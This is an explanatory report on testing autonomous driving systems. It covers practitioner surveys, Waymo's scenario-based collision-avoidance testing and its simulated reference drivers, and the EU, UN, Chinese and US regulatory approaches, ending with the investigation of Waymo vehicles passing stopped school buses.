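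Monitoring after release then checks the assumptions. For example, a safety case might assume that a car with a trailer cuts in once every 1,000 hours of driving. If the fleet encounters such a cut-in every 100 hours, that part of the risk is ten times as high as the developer calculated, and the safety case needs revising even if every coverage figure is still 100%.

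## How developers choose and combine the approaches

Developers rarely publish details of how they test, so researchers have asked them directly. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed one developer at each of ten companies, then surveyed 100 people who work on driving systems. Song and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven companies in Sweden in 2022. The 2026 review by Song and colleagues involved 21 practitioners at one carmaker.

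### Practice around 2021

All ten developers whom Lou and colleagues interviewed worked on modular systems, as did 69% of the respondents to their survey. Simulation was the most common kind of testing, used by 87% of respondents, while 57% tested real vehicles and 52% tested single components, mainly perception networks.

Most respondents based their scenarios on common driving situations and their own driving experience. Over half also used public data sets, and some used traffic law or crash reports. Companies mostly looked for situations nobody had thought of by driving more on public roads. On a California highway, one company found that its system had trouble detecting lane lines at sunset, a problem its scenario tests had not revealed. Small companies could not afford the fleets needed for this kind of testing.

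Developers also used simulation for regression testing. Staging a set of scenarios on a closed track took two weeks to a month, too long to repeat for every software change, so one developer kept a library of simulated scenarios and reran them automatically. But the scenarios were slow to build. A simple cut-in took 258 lines of code in OpenSCENARIO, a format for describing scenarios, and 65% of respondents found the simulators' tools cumbersome. Chat2Scenic and similar tools now try to automate this work.

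The survey's percentages do not describe the industry well, because 54% of respondents worked at universities or research institutes. Only about 5% of the 1,978 people who received the survey completed it.

### What the Swedish interviewees used

Testers in the 2022 interviews still chose most scenarios by hand. An engineer at one manufacturer told Song and colleagues that scenario creation there relied mainly on expert knowledge, which provided a good foundation but soon stopped increasing coverage. Another interviewee considered experts too subjective because their own experience shapes which risks they notice.

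Recorded data helped with coverage but cost a lot. To test automatic emergency braking, one manufacturer collected hundreds of thousands of kilometers of driving. Its engineers defined a hazardous event, such as full braking for no reason, searched the recordings for everything that triggered it, and used those moments as tests. A company that works this way has to collect and label the data, extract the scenarios, and keep adding recordings as the system changes. Companies without a fleet relied on published data and reports.

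Few interviewees used search algorithms, although all were interested in them. One pair used search to explore a system's weaknesses, and another used similar methods to create partly hidden or rotated images for a perception network. Interviewees mainly questioned whether the resulting scenarios could happen in traffic. They also found failures hard to interpret and said that searches often did not account for sensor quality. One engineer warned that without a good sensor simulation, a search finds weaknesses only in the modules after perception.

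The interviewees agreed that no single approach was enough. One manufacturer used all three on its systems and analyzed what each had missed. Song and colleagues describe two ways to combine expert knowledge and data. In the first, experts name a scenario, such as a cut-in followed by hard braking, and recordings show how often it happens. In the second, software extracts scenarios from recordings and experts decide which are dangerous.

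### What one carmaker wanted from research

Four practitioners proposed the review's 12 open questions about testing. Five practitioners, including one of those four, rated the questions out of 5. They rated questions about end-to-end systems highest. The question of how to reuse safety evidence after frequent software updates received 3.8, and general questions about coverage and completeness received 2.8 to 3.4.

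Five people rated the questions, so if one of them changed a score by one point, that question's average would move by 0.2. The top two questions (4.4) lead the next one, on validating simulations (4.2), by the same amount. The high ratings for end-to-end systems are more convincing as a group, because all three questions about them averaged at least 4.0.

The practitioners had asked how testing should change when a company replaces a modular system with an end-to-end one. Song and colleagues first searched for papers close to that question, found few, and widened the search to any method for testing end-to-end systems. They screened 1,389 papers and selected 17, of which 16 describe ways to generate critical scenarios and do not directly address the practitioners' question.

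The remaining paper, on SAFR-AV, addresses completeness. The practitioners found it highly relevant because they already used recordings in a similar way, but it did not settle how much coverage they should aim for or could realistically reach.

All 21 practitioners helped assess the papers after hearing a short summary of each method. They valued realism most and generally preferred methods that learn from real traffic or limit what other road users can do. They were doubtful about methods that provoke any rule violation, such as speeding, without checking whether the situation is plausible.

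The obstacles to adoption were often practical. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that its tools could not fully search or modify, so a search algorithm would have little to vary. Several methods chained many separate tools, and fitting them into the existing toolchain would take a lot of engineering. Another obstacle was the large number of parameters in realistic scenarios. These judgments were based on summaries, and a trial could make them more or less favorable. Two of the review's four authors work at Volvo Cars, though the paper does not name the company it studied.

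The three studies cannot show how practice changed between 2021 and 2026, because their participants were different kinds of people. In 2021, 31% of survey respondents worked on end-to-end systems, and in 2026 such systems were one carmaker's main concern. The industry may have shifted, or this carmaker may differ from the survey respondents. The carmaker already used techniques like subset simulation, but it may have used them in 2022 too, so this does not show that advanced sampling has spread since then.

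### Stage of development

Two engineers in the Swedish interviews chose their tests according to how mature the system was:

| Stage | State of the system | Focus of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Prototype without final requirements or design | Simple, common scenarios, which may still fail |
| Middle | Main modules built and connected | The newest functions, such as perception |
| Mature | Complete vehicle on public roads | Complex and extreme scenarios, such as abrupt cut-ins and bad weather |

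The developers decided when to move from one stage to the next based on experience, without a fixed threshold. The order makes sense because search has little advantage over random sampling while failures are still common. Expert scenarios are also available before the company has a vehicle that can record data.

Developers still need to test common scenarios at the mature stage. Two other interviewees wanted every software release to pass a growing catalog of known scenarios, because a system that handles extreme cases may still fail in ordinary ones. The CCTest results support this reasoning, since several systems passed a hard test but failed an easier one.

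### Breadth of the ODD

The interviewees disagreed about whether experts could find enough scenarios for a system with a narrow operational design domain (ODD), such as a vehicle that stays within a confined area. An engineer at one manufacturer thought they might, because experts could recognize most of the critical scenarios and the vehicle could respond to anything else with a safe fallback, such as slowing down or pulling over. A specialist at another manufacturer thought it highly unlikely that anyone could list every hazard, even in a narrow ODD. Falling objects such as loose wheels cause many accidents each year, and no one can write a test for each way an object might fall.

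Neither interviewee offered measurements, but the argument depends largely on how well the fallback works, which in turn depends heavily on speed. A shuttle travelling at 5 m/s that reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 4.6 m. With the same reaction time and braking, a car at 25 m/s needs 64.6 m. The shuttle can therefore stop for many objects no expert listed, if it detects them, but stopping does not protect it from a wheel rolling toward it. Experts may be enough to list the maneuvers in a narrow ODD, but the fallback still needs tests with objects they did not foresee.

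A vehicle may also leave a narrow ODD. The same specialist called the change from one ODD to another a gray area that can expose further critical scenarios.

### Liability

The specialist also said that the choice of tests depends on who is responsible for the result. A supplier that delivers only the driving software has limited responsibility, so it may concentrate on finding and fixing problem scenarios. A vehicle maker is responsible for the safety of the whole vehicle and has to show that the vehicle can handle all relevant scenarios in its ODD.

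The supplier and the vehicle maker would therefore use the same methods differently. For the supplier, a search that finds 20 different failures is a good result because each failure shows something to repair. The vehicle maker also needs evidence about the scenarios in which the search found no failures, which requires coverage measures, recordings of ordinary traffic and estimates of failure rates. This account of the incentives comes from one interviewee, and each company's legal duties depend on the country.

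### How Waymo builds its collision-avoidance tests

Waymo develops a driving system and runs the robotaxi service that uses it, so it needs both kinds of evidence. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, all of whom worked at Waymo, describe one of its test programs in unusual detail in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The program covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require an urgent response, such as a sudden cut-in or a driver running a red light. Other programs cover sensor failures.

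Engineers first combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, maneuvers and road features. They then remove combinations that are outside the ODD or cannot produce a conflict. For example, two cars that approach from opposite directions and both turn right will not cross paths. Engineers also add factors that make a conflict harder to handle, such as a low sun or a parked truck that blocks the view.

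Next, they compare the list with US crash databases to see whether it omits any known type of crash. Crash reports contain little detail about how the vehicles moved beforehand, so Waymo also gets realistic speeds and accelerations from dashcam footage and from studies that recorded ordinary drivers' crashes and near misses.

When Waymo prepared for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started from the scenarios for its earlier service around Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. Each source contributed something different:

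| Source | Approach | What it added for the new cities |
|---|---|---|
| Chandler scenarios | Mixed | Common conflicts, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars |
| Comparison of the two ODDs | Knowledge-based | Light rail crossings, while roundabouts dropped out |
| Human crashes and near misses | Data-driven | A check for missing crash types, and realistic speeds |
| Waymo's recorded drives | Data-driven | Evidence of which situations were more common than in Chandler |
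| Takeovers by test drivers | Data-driven | Conflicts that the other sources had missed |

The recorded drives showed that scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at high speed 17 times as often in San Francisco as in Chandler, and that groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely. Waymo's existing scenarios included scooters on the road and in crosswalks, but too few in which a rider suddenly left the crosswalk, so engineers added more. They also created scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

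Testing every combination of values would take far too many runs, so Waymo selects representative combinations. For example, if a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. The engineers instead vary the parked cars that hide the driveway, because those affect the test more.

For most scenarios, drivers act out the conflict on a closed track while a Waymo vehicle's sensors record it. The drivers can keep a safe distance because engineers can later move the other car closer or make it faster in simulation. Mannequins replace pedestrians when the maneuver is too dangerous. Waymo simulates the sensor data for conflicts at high speed or with light rail vehicles, which are too dangerous or impractical to stage.

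The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo judges each run by whether the vehicle collides and how severe the injuries would probably be, so the evaluation is black-box. Running the tests requires much more access, because the simulator runs Waymo's perception, prediction and planning software and delays each module by its 95th-percentile running time on the road. An outside tester could not reproduce this setup without Waymo's help.

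### A simulated human as the standard

Some of these conflicts are impossible to avoid, so "no collision" would be an unfair requirement. Waymo instead compares its system with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". This driver is sober and already looking toward the danger. It responds after a time

$$t_{response} = a + b\,t_{ramp}$$

where *t*<sub>ramp</sub> is how long the surprising event takes to develop. Researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the reactions of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. A smaller *a* makes the simulated driver faster and the test stricter, and Waymo uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

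Suppose *a* is 0.6 s, *b* is 0.5, and a car takes 1 s to move into the ego vehicle's lane. The reference driver responds after 1.1 s. If the other car is 10 m/s slower and the reference driver brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 10 × 1.1 + 8.3 = 19.3 m when the lane change begins. With *a* at 0.9 s, it would need 22.3 m. The two versions give different results only at gaps between these limits:

| Gap (m) | Reference driver, *a* = 0.6 s | Slower version, *a* = 0.9 s | Separates the two? |
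|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Avoids the crash | Avoids the crash | No |
| 21 | Avoids the crash | Crashes | Yes |
| 10 | Crashes | Crashes | No |

Waymo checks its scenarios by running several versions of NIEON with different response times and testing whether their crash rates differ statistically. If the rates do not differ in some group of scenarios, engineers add more scenarios to that group. The check does not use the driving system's results, so those results cannot influence which groups engineers expand.

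To pass, the system must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries. It must do so separately for vehicles, for pedestrians and cyclists, and for each of 35 smaller groups of similar conflicts. Avoiding 100 more collisions with cars therefore does not make up for five extra collisions with cyclists. The release for San Francisco and Phoenix passed. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen, so the result is not a failure rate.

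NIEON is better than any real driver in that it never looks away and gets the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right without having to choose in advance. But Waymo sets the value of *a*, so an outsider needs to know that value to judge how hard the test is to pass.

Scanlon (2026) directly compares Waymo's system with NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The difference of two collisions is too small to show which is better at avoiding crashes, but the results suggest that NIEON is a demanding standard.

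### A reference driver that also steers and plans

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a more detailed model called ReD (Reference Driver), which it uses to assess how well its system avoids crashes. NIEON focuses on when a person would react, while ReD also models which maneuver the person chooses and how they adjust it as the situation changes. ReD can slow down for a risk before a conflict begins. It needs no human annotation, so it could run on thousands of scenarios. Waymo does not state in the announcement whether ReD has replaced NIEON in the acceptance test.

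*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. The paper's simulated driver constantly predicts what the other vehicle might do and initially expects it to obey traffic rules. When events differ from what the driver expects and wants, a measure of surprise builds up. Once this measure passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

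In one run, the ego vehicle was following another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 s behind it, when the other car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to notice, because people cannot detect small changes in how fast an object grows in their view. Another 0.6 s passed before enough surprise had built up to prompt a new plan, and moving the foot to the brake took 0.2 s. The ego vehicle therefore began to slow after 1.4 s.

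Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior in two types of conflict. They then tested it with the same settings on a third type, in which a car turns right into the driver's path, and report that it closely reproduced human behavior there too. It was less accurate in some details. For example, when an oncoming car moved only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

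The model also reproduced human failures. In a driving simulator, most people crashed when an oncoming car approached on a collision course at a shallow angle, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers increased the number of plans it evaluated tenfold, the crash rate fell to 52%. If ReD has the same limits, a driving system could crash often in this situation and still match its human standard. That standard is reasonable for a comparison with a competent driver, but developers need another test to find the crashes that only a faster planner could avoid.

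### From a takeover to a regression test

Waymo's scenario set also grows during road testing. A problem on the road becomes a permanent test in five steps:

1. A test driver takes over from the system on a public road.
2. Engineers simulate what would have happened without the takeover.
3. If the simulation ends in a collision that another road user started, they look for a similar scenario in the database.
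4. If there is none, they build a set of scenarios to represent the event, using the recorded sensor data, a reenactment on a track or a synthetic simulation.
5. Later software releases run the new scenarios along with the old ones.

Suppose a van reverses out of a driveway across two lanes and the test driver of a Waymo vehicle brakes. A simulation shows that the system would have hit the van if the test driver had not braked. This result involves some guesswork, because the van's driver might have stopped if the Waymo vehicle had kept going. Engineers can then vary the van's speed and distance, so that a later release has to handle similar maneuvers as well as the recorded one.

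Before the launch in San Francisco and Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 such simulated collisions. The database already covered 313 of them. The other 106, or 25%, led to new scenarios, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Kusano and colleagues take these results as evidence that the database covered most conflicts. But expert analysis, crash records and years of earlier testing had still missed a quarter of the collisions, which is a strong argument for combining sources.

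Apart from such additions, the set stays the same between releases so that engineers can compare them. In one group of simulated pedestrian crossings, a new release had more collisions than the previous one. The old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked harder and earlier. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious, and it changed nothing because the release still met the standard. People had to decide whether the change revealed by the regression test was an improvement.

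Small differences between releases can also be due to chance. When Waymo ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the number of collisions in a scenario group usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios. To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track before each new driverless launch and requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. The track tests use soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins because the vehicle must be able to hit them safely, so they provide little direct evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the set.

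### Where search fits

Waymo left adaptive search out of this program. A search picks different scenarios for each release, so a change in the number of crashes could come from the scenarios rather than the software. However, developers can gradually tune the system to a fixed set, especially because Waymo can also use the set to test individual changes during development.

Waymo uses other programs to find unknown failures. It runs new software on large amounts of recorded driving, in what it calls "simulated deployments", and also generates difficult synthetic scenes. If either method reveals a new conflict, engineers can add it to the fixed set used for regression testing. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already listed collision avoidance as one of several scenario-based programs, alongside tests of basic driving skills.

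Developers consider more than these tests when deciding whether to deploy. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it releases a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or changes vehicles. The criteria combine measurements with expert judgment, and internal safety committees review the remaining risk. After deployment, Waymo checks its predictions against the crash data described earlier.

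## How regulators and outside assessors test

Regulators and other outsiders usually have only the finished vehicle, the documents its manufacturer provides, and reports of what happened on the road. Waymo, by contrast, can run its own software through more than 13,000 scenarios before a release.

### What an outsider can see

| Outsider | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher or consumer group that buys a car | How the car drives | Stage scenarios on a track |
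| Passenger or bystander | One trip or one incident | Film it and report it |
| Approval authority | The car, the manufacturer's documents and its test results | Set track tests, check driving on public roads, audit documents, simulate faults |
| Defect investigator | Reports, videos and data requested from the company | Reconstruct incidents and look for a pattern |

Robotaxis are generally not for sale, so a consumer group can ride in one but needs the operator's help to stage a cut-in on a track.

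Most outside testing is black-box and uses scenarios based on expert knowledge. Search is rarely practical without the manufacturer's software because it needs many runs. If staging one cut-in takes 15 minutes, an eight-hour day on a track allows 32 runs, whereas the search experiments described earlier often used hundreds.

An auditor gets some inside information by reading how the modules should work. This is not a gray-box test, because a gray-box tester reads the messages the modules exchanged during a run.

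### Track and road tests in the EU

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for the driving system. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

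The EU originally allowed only 1,500 registrations per year of each type of autonomous vehicle. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added the technical requirements needed to lift this limit, starting with valet parking.

The 2022 regulation lists the minimum tests that the authority must conduct or witness, except those outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h. In another, the car ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. The vehicle must also not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a harmless object, such as a manhole cover. These are black-box tests with knowledge-based scenarios.

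For cut-ins, testers vary the gap, the speed difference and how quickly the other vehicle moves sideways. The other vehicle can be a car, a motorcycle or a bicycle, and it may accelerate or brake. The tests must include cut-ins in which the automated vehicle can avoid a collision and cut-ins in which it cannot.

The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the authority then chooses the combinations of values to test. Unannounced values make it harder to tune a system to the test, but also harder to compare two vehicles, and rare faults remain difficult to find. If a system fails in 5% of the permitted combinations, a tester who draws 32 at random has an 81% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in only 1%, the chance falls to about 28%.

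An authority can keep results comparable by drawing the test values once, using them for every vehicle, and publishing them afterward, but it would then need new values for the next round. The EU regulation requires the test report to record the chosen values so that others can repeat the test.

The authority also checks how the vehicle drives on public roads, including at junctions, roundabouts and roadworks. These drives show whether the system follows traffic rules and cooperates with other drivers. They are a poor way to test emergencies, because the tester cannot safely stage events such as a car cutting in among public traffic.

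Under the valet parking rules, a manufacturer's declarations can affect how difficult a test is. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision in its direction of travel. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the size of this object, which represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A system that misses small children could therefore get an easier test unless the authority rejects the declared size or adds its own test.

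### Documents and simulated faults

Track tests cover only a few conditions, so the manufacturer must show by other means that the vehicle is safe in the rest of its ODD. The manufacturer gives the authority a description of the sensors, the main components, the signals between them and the conditions in which the system works. The regulation requires an outline of the software's architecture and design methods, which is far less than a white-box tester would need.

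The manufacturer can keep the detailed hazard analysis but must let the authority inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's engineering offices. The authority also inspects the manufacturer's test plans and results, and may consider coverage measures. It uses spot checks to judge whether the safety argument is logical and whether the system implements it.

An audit is more useful when combined with a track test, because the track results must match the manufacturer's description. Suppose the documents give a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s². In the earlier cut-in example, with a gap of 15 m and a speed difference of 10 m/s, the vehicle should miss the other car by 1.7 m. If it misses by only 0.7 m, it still passes the "no collision" oracle, but it probably reacted 0.1 s late or braked too gently. The authority can ask the manufacturer to explain the 1 m difference, which a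 tester without the documents would not have noticed.

One part of the EU procedure is a gray-box test, in which testers send artificial signals to individual components to imitate a fault, then check how the vehicle reacts. For example, they could imitate a failed radar and see whether the vehicle stops safely. But a perception network can mistake a trailer for a building even when every component works, so the authority must also test situations that are difficult to perceive.

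The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, which covers how it develops, tests, monitors and updates the vehicle. The certificate lasts at most three years. An audit of the system can reveal that a company has no reliable way to track faults, but it provides only indirect evidence about a particular vehicle, because a company can follow good procedures and still miss a fault.

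Deeper access creates difficulties for both manufacturers and authorities. Manufacturers risk exposing trade secrets. Inspection on their premises reduces that risk but prevents independent researchers from checking the evidence. Authorities need people who can assess the evidence, and the EU requires assessors to know the standards for equipment faults and for SOTIF. An authority that received the full source code would need still more specialists.

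### Judging the manufacturer's simulator

Simulation can support an EU approval but cannot replace the required physical tests. The authority assesses a simulator's credibility by what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its models and code are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and its ODD.

The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical tests and identify the inputs that most affect the simulated results. It must then estimate the remaining uncertainty and, where necessary, add a safety margin. In the cut-in example, if the simulated reaction time could be wrong by 0.1 s, avoiding a collision by 0.5 m in simulation would be too close to count as a pass.

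The authority can run physical tests to check the simulator. It has good reason to include some that the manufacturer did not use, because a simulator adjusted to match 20 track tests may reproduce those well but still mispredict what happens on a wet road or near a motorcycle.

This review lets the authority see evidence from far more runs than it could stage itself. But the manufacturer still chooses most of the scenarios, so they may be incomplete even if the simulator is credible.

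### Reporting after approval

EU manufacturers must keep providing evidence once their vehicles are on the road. They must report a collision without delay if the driving system was active and someone needed medical help, an airbag deployed, or the damage exceeded a set threshold. They have a month to report other serious events, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary.

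A yearly report must show whether the system performs as well as the authority expected when it approved the vehicle. It gives the number of events per hour or per kilometer, which the US crash database alone cannot provide. Authorities can also ask for the supporting data.

This is a form of data-driven testing, and it can reveal situations that the track tests left out. But it depends on the manufacturer's ability to recognize an event. If the system never detects that it has broken a rule and nobody complains, the event may not appear in any report.

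### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, sets common requirements that countries can adopt into their own law, including countries without an approval system, such as the United States.

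The UNECE's draft global regulation on automated driving systems requires the manufacturer to make a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the other main parts of the draft as an audited safety management system, credible test methods, and monitoring and reporting after release.

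In March 2026, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, similarly notes that the draft set no single performance threshold.

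This flexibility lets the same rules cover a shuttle, a robotaxi and a motorway truck, which would need very different track tests. It also gives the assessor more influence over the result. Two authorities could disagree about whether the scenarios in the same safety case are sufficient, which is less likely with a test that fixes the speed and gap.

The rules are still developing. In November 2026, seven parties including China, the EU and the United States proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, described the adopted texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of a regulatory framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

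### China's mandatory standard

On July 30, 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 automated driving systems. The standard takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's safety procedures, an audit of the product's safety file, and tests by a third party.

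The third party uses track, road and simulation tests, each with its own national standard. China's industry ministry says the country has created a unified set of standard test scenarios (*Beijing Youth Daily*, 2026). These scenarios should make results from different laboratories easier to compare than safety cases, but they also give manufacturers a clearer target to tune their systems to.

The scenarios also reflect local traffic. Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told Xinhua (2026) that they include electric bicycles. He also said that a level 3 system must monitor whether the driver can take over, using at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and reach a judgment at least every 30 seconds. An outsider can test this without seeing the software. They can ask a driver in a stationary test rig or on a closed track to close their eyes, then time how long the warning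 takes to appear.

More requirements may follow. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes a draft traffic law that would require a qualified institution to test whether each automated vehicle follows traffic rules before it can enter the market. In November 2026, a standards committee published draft guidance on testing end-to-end systems. Neither was final in late November.

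### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government does not approve a driving system before sale. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless vehicles. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, collects crash reports and can investigate defects and seek a recall. In Xiao's interview, Sifakis preferred China's compliance tests to the US practice of relying on companies' own published statistics, though he accepted that such tests might slow development.

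The four regimes use the same kinds of evidence in different ways:

| Evidence and approach | EU | UN rules | China | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track tests (black-box, knowledge-based) | Minimum list, with values chosen by the authority | Part of the manufacturer's evidence | Third-party tests | Not required before sale |
| Road tests (mostly black-box) | Checks in real traffic | Part of the manufacturer's evidence | Third-party tests | Not required before sale |
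| Documents and procedures (partial inside information) | Audit, with confidential files open to inspection | Safety case and audit | Company review and safety-file audit | Available on request during an investigation |
| Simulation (access depends on the manufacturer) | Credibility review | Credibility review | Third-party tests | No review before sale |
| Events after release (data-driven) | Urgent, one-month and yearly reports | Monitoring and reports | Mandatory data recording, with further incident rules in preparation | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

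The US approach lets companies release and update software quickly, and driving on public roads provides evidence that no track test can. But the regulator may learn of a fault only after the public has been exposed to it.

### Waymo and the school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta breaking this rule. The vehicle stopped, then drove around the front of the bus.

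The school district in Austin, Texas, then used video from its bus cameras to report 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to correct the software. It had installed an update by November 17, but the district reported further violations after that date. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

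Waymo had released the software after its own safety checks, which either missed the behavior or did not lead the company to hold the release back. The school-bus rule is easy to turn into a knowledge-based test, but the result depends on when the test ends. The vehicle in Atlanta would have passed a test that ended as soon as it stopped for the bus. The oracle has to require the vehicle to remain stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts the stop arm.

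Crash reports did not reveal the problem because the vehicles passed the buses without hitting anyone. NHTSA could watch the videos, read the school district's account and require Waymo to answer questions. This evidence established what the vehicles had done, but investigators needed Waymo's internal records to find out whether perception had missed the signals or planning had responded to them incorrectly.

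The EU's rule for urgent reports applies to collisions, so it would not have covered these passes either. But a manufacturer there must tell authorities within a month if it changes a system to correct a newly discovered, serious safety problem, so a software fix like Waymo's would have required a report even without a crash. This requirement would not have helped authorities learn of the problem before the manufacturer did, but the cameras on Austin's buses could.
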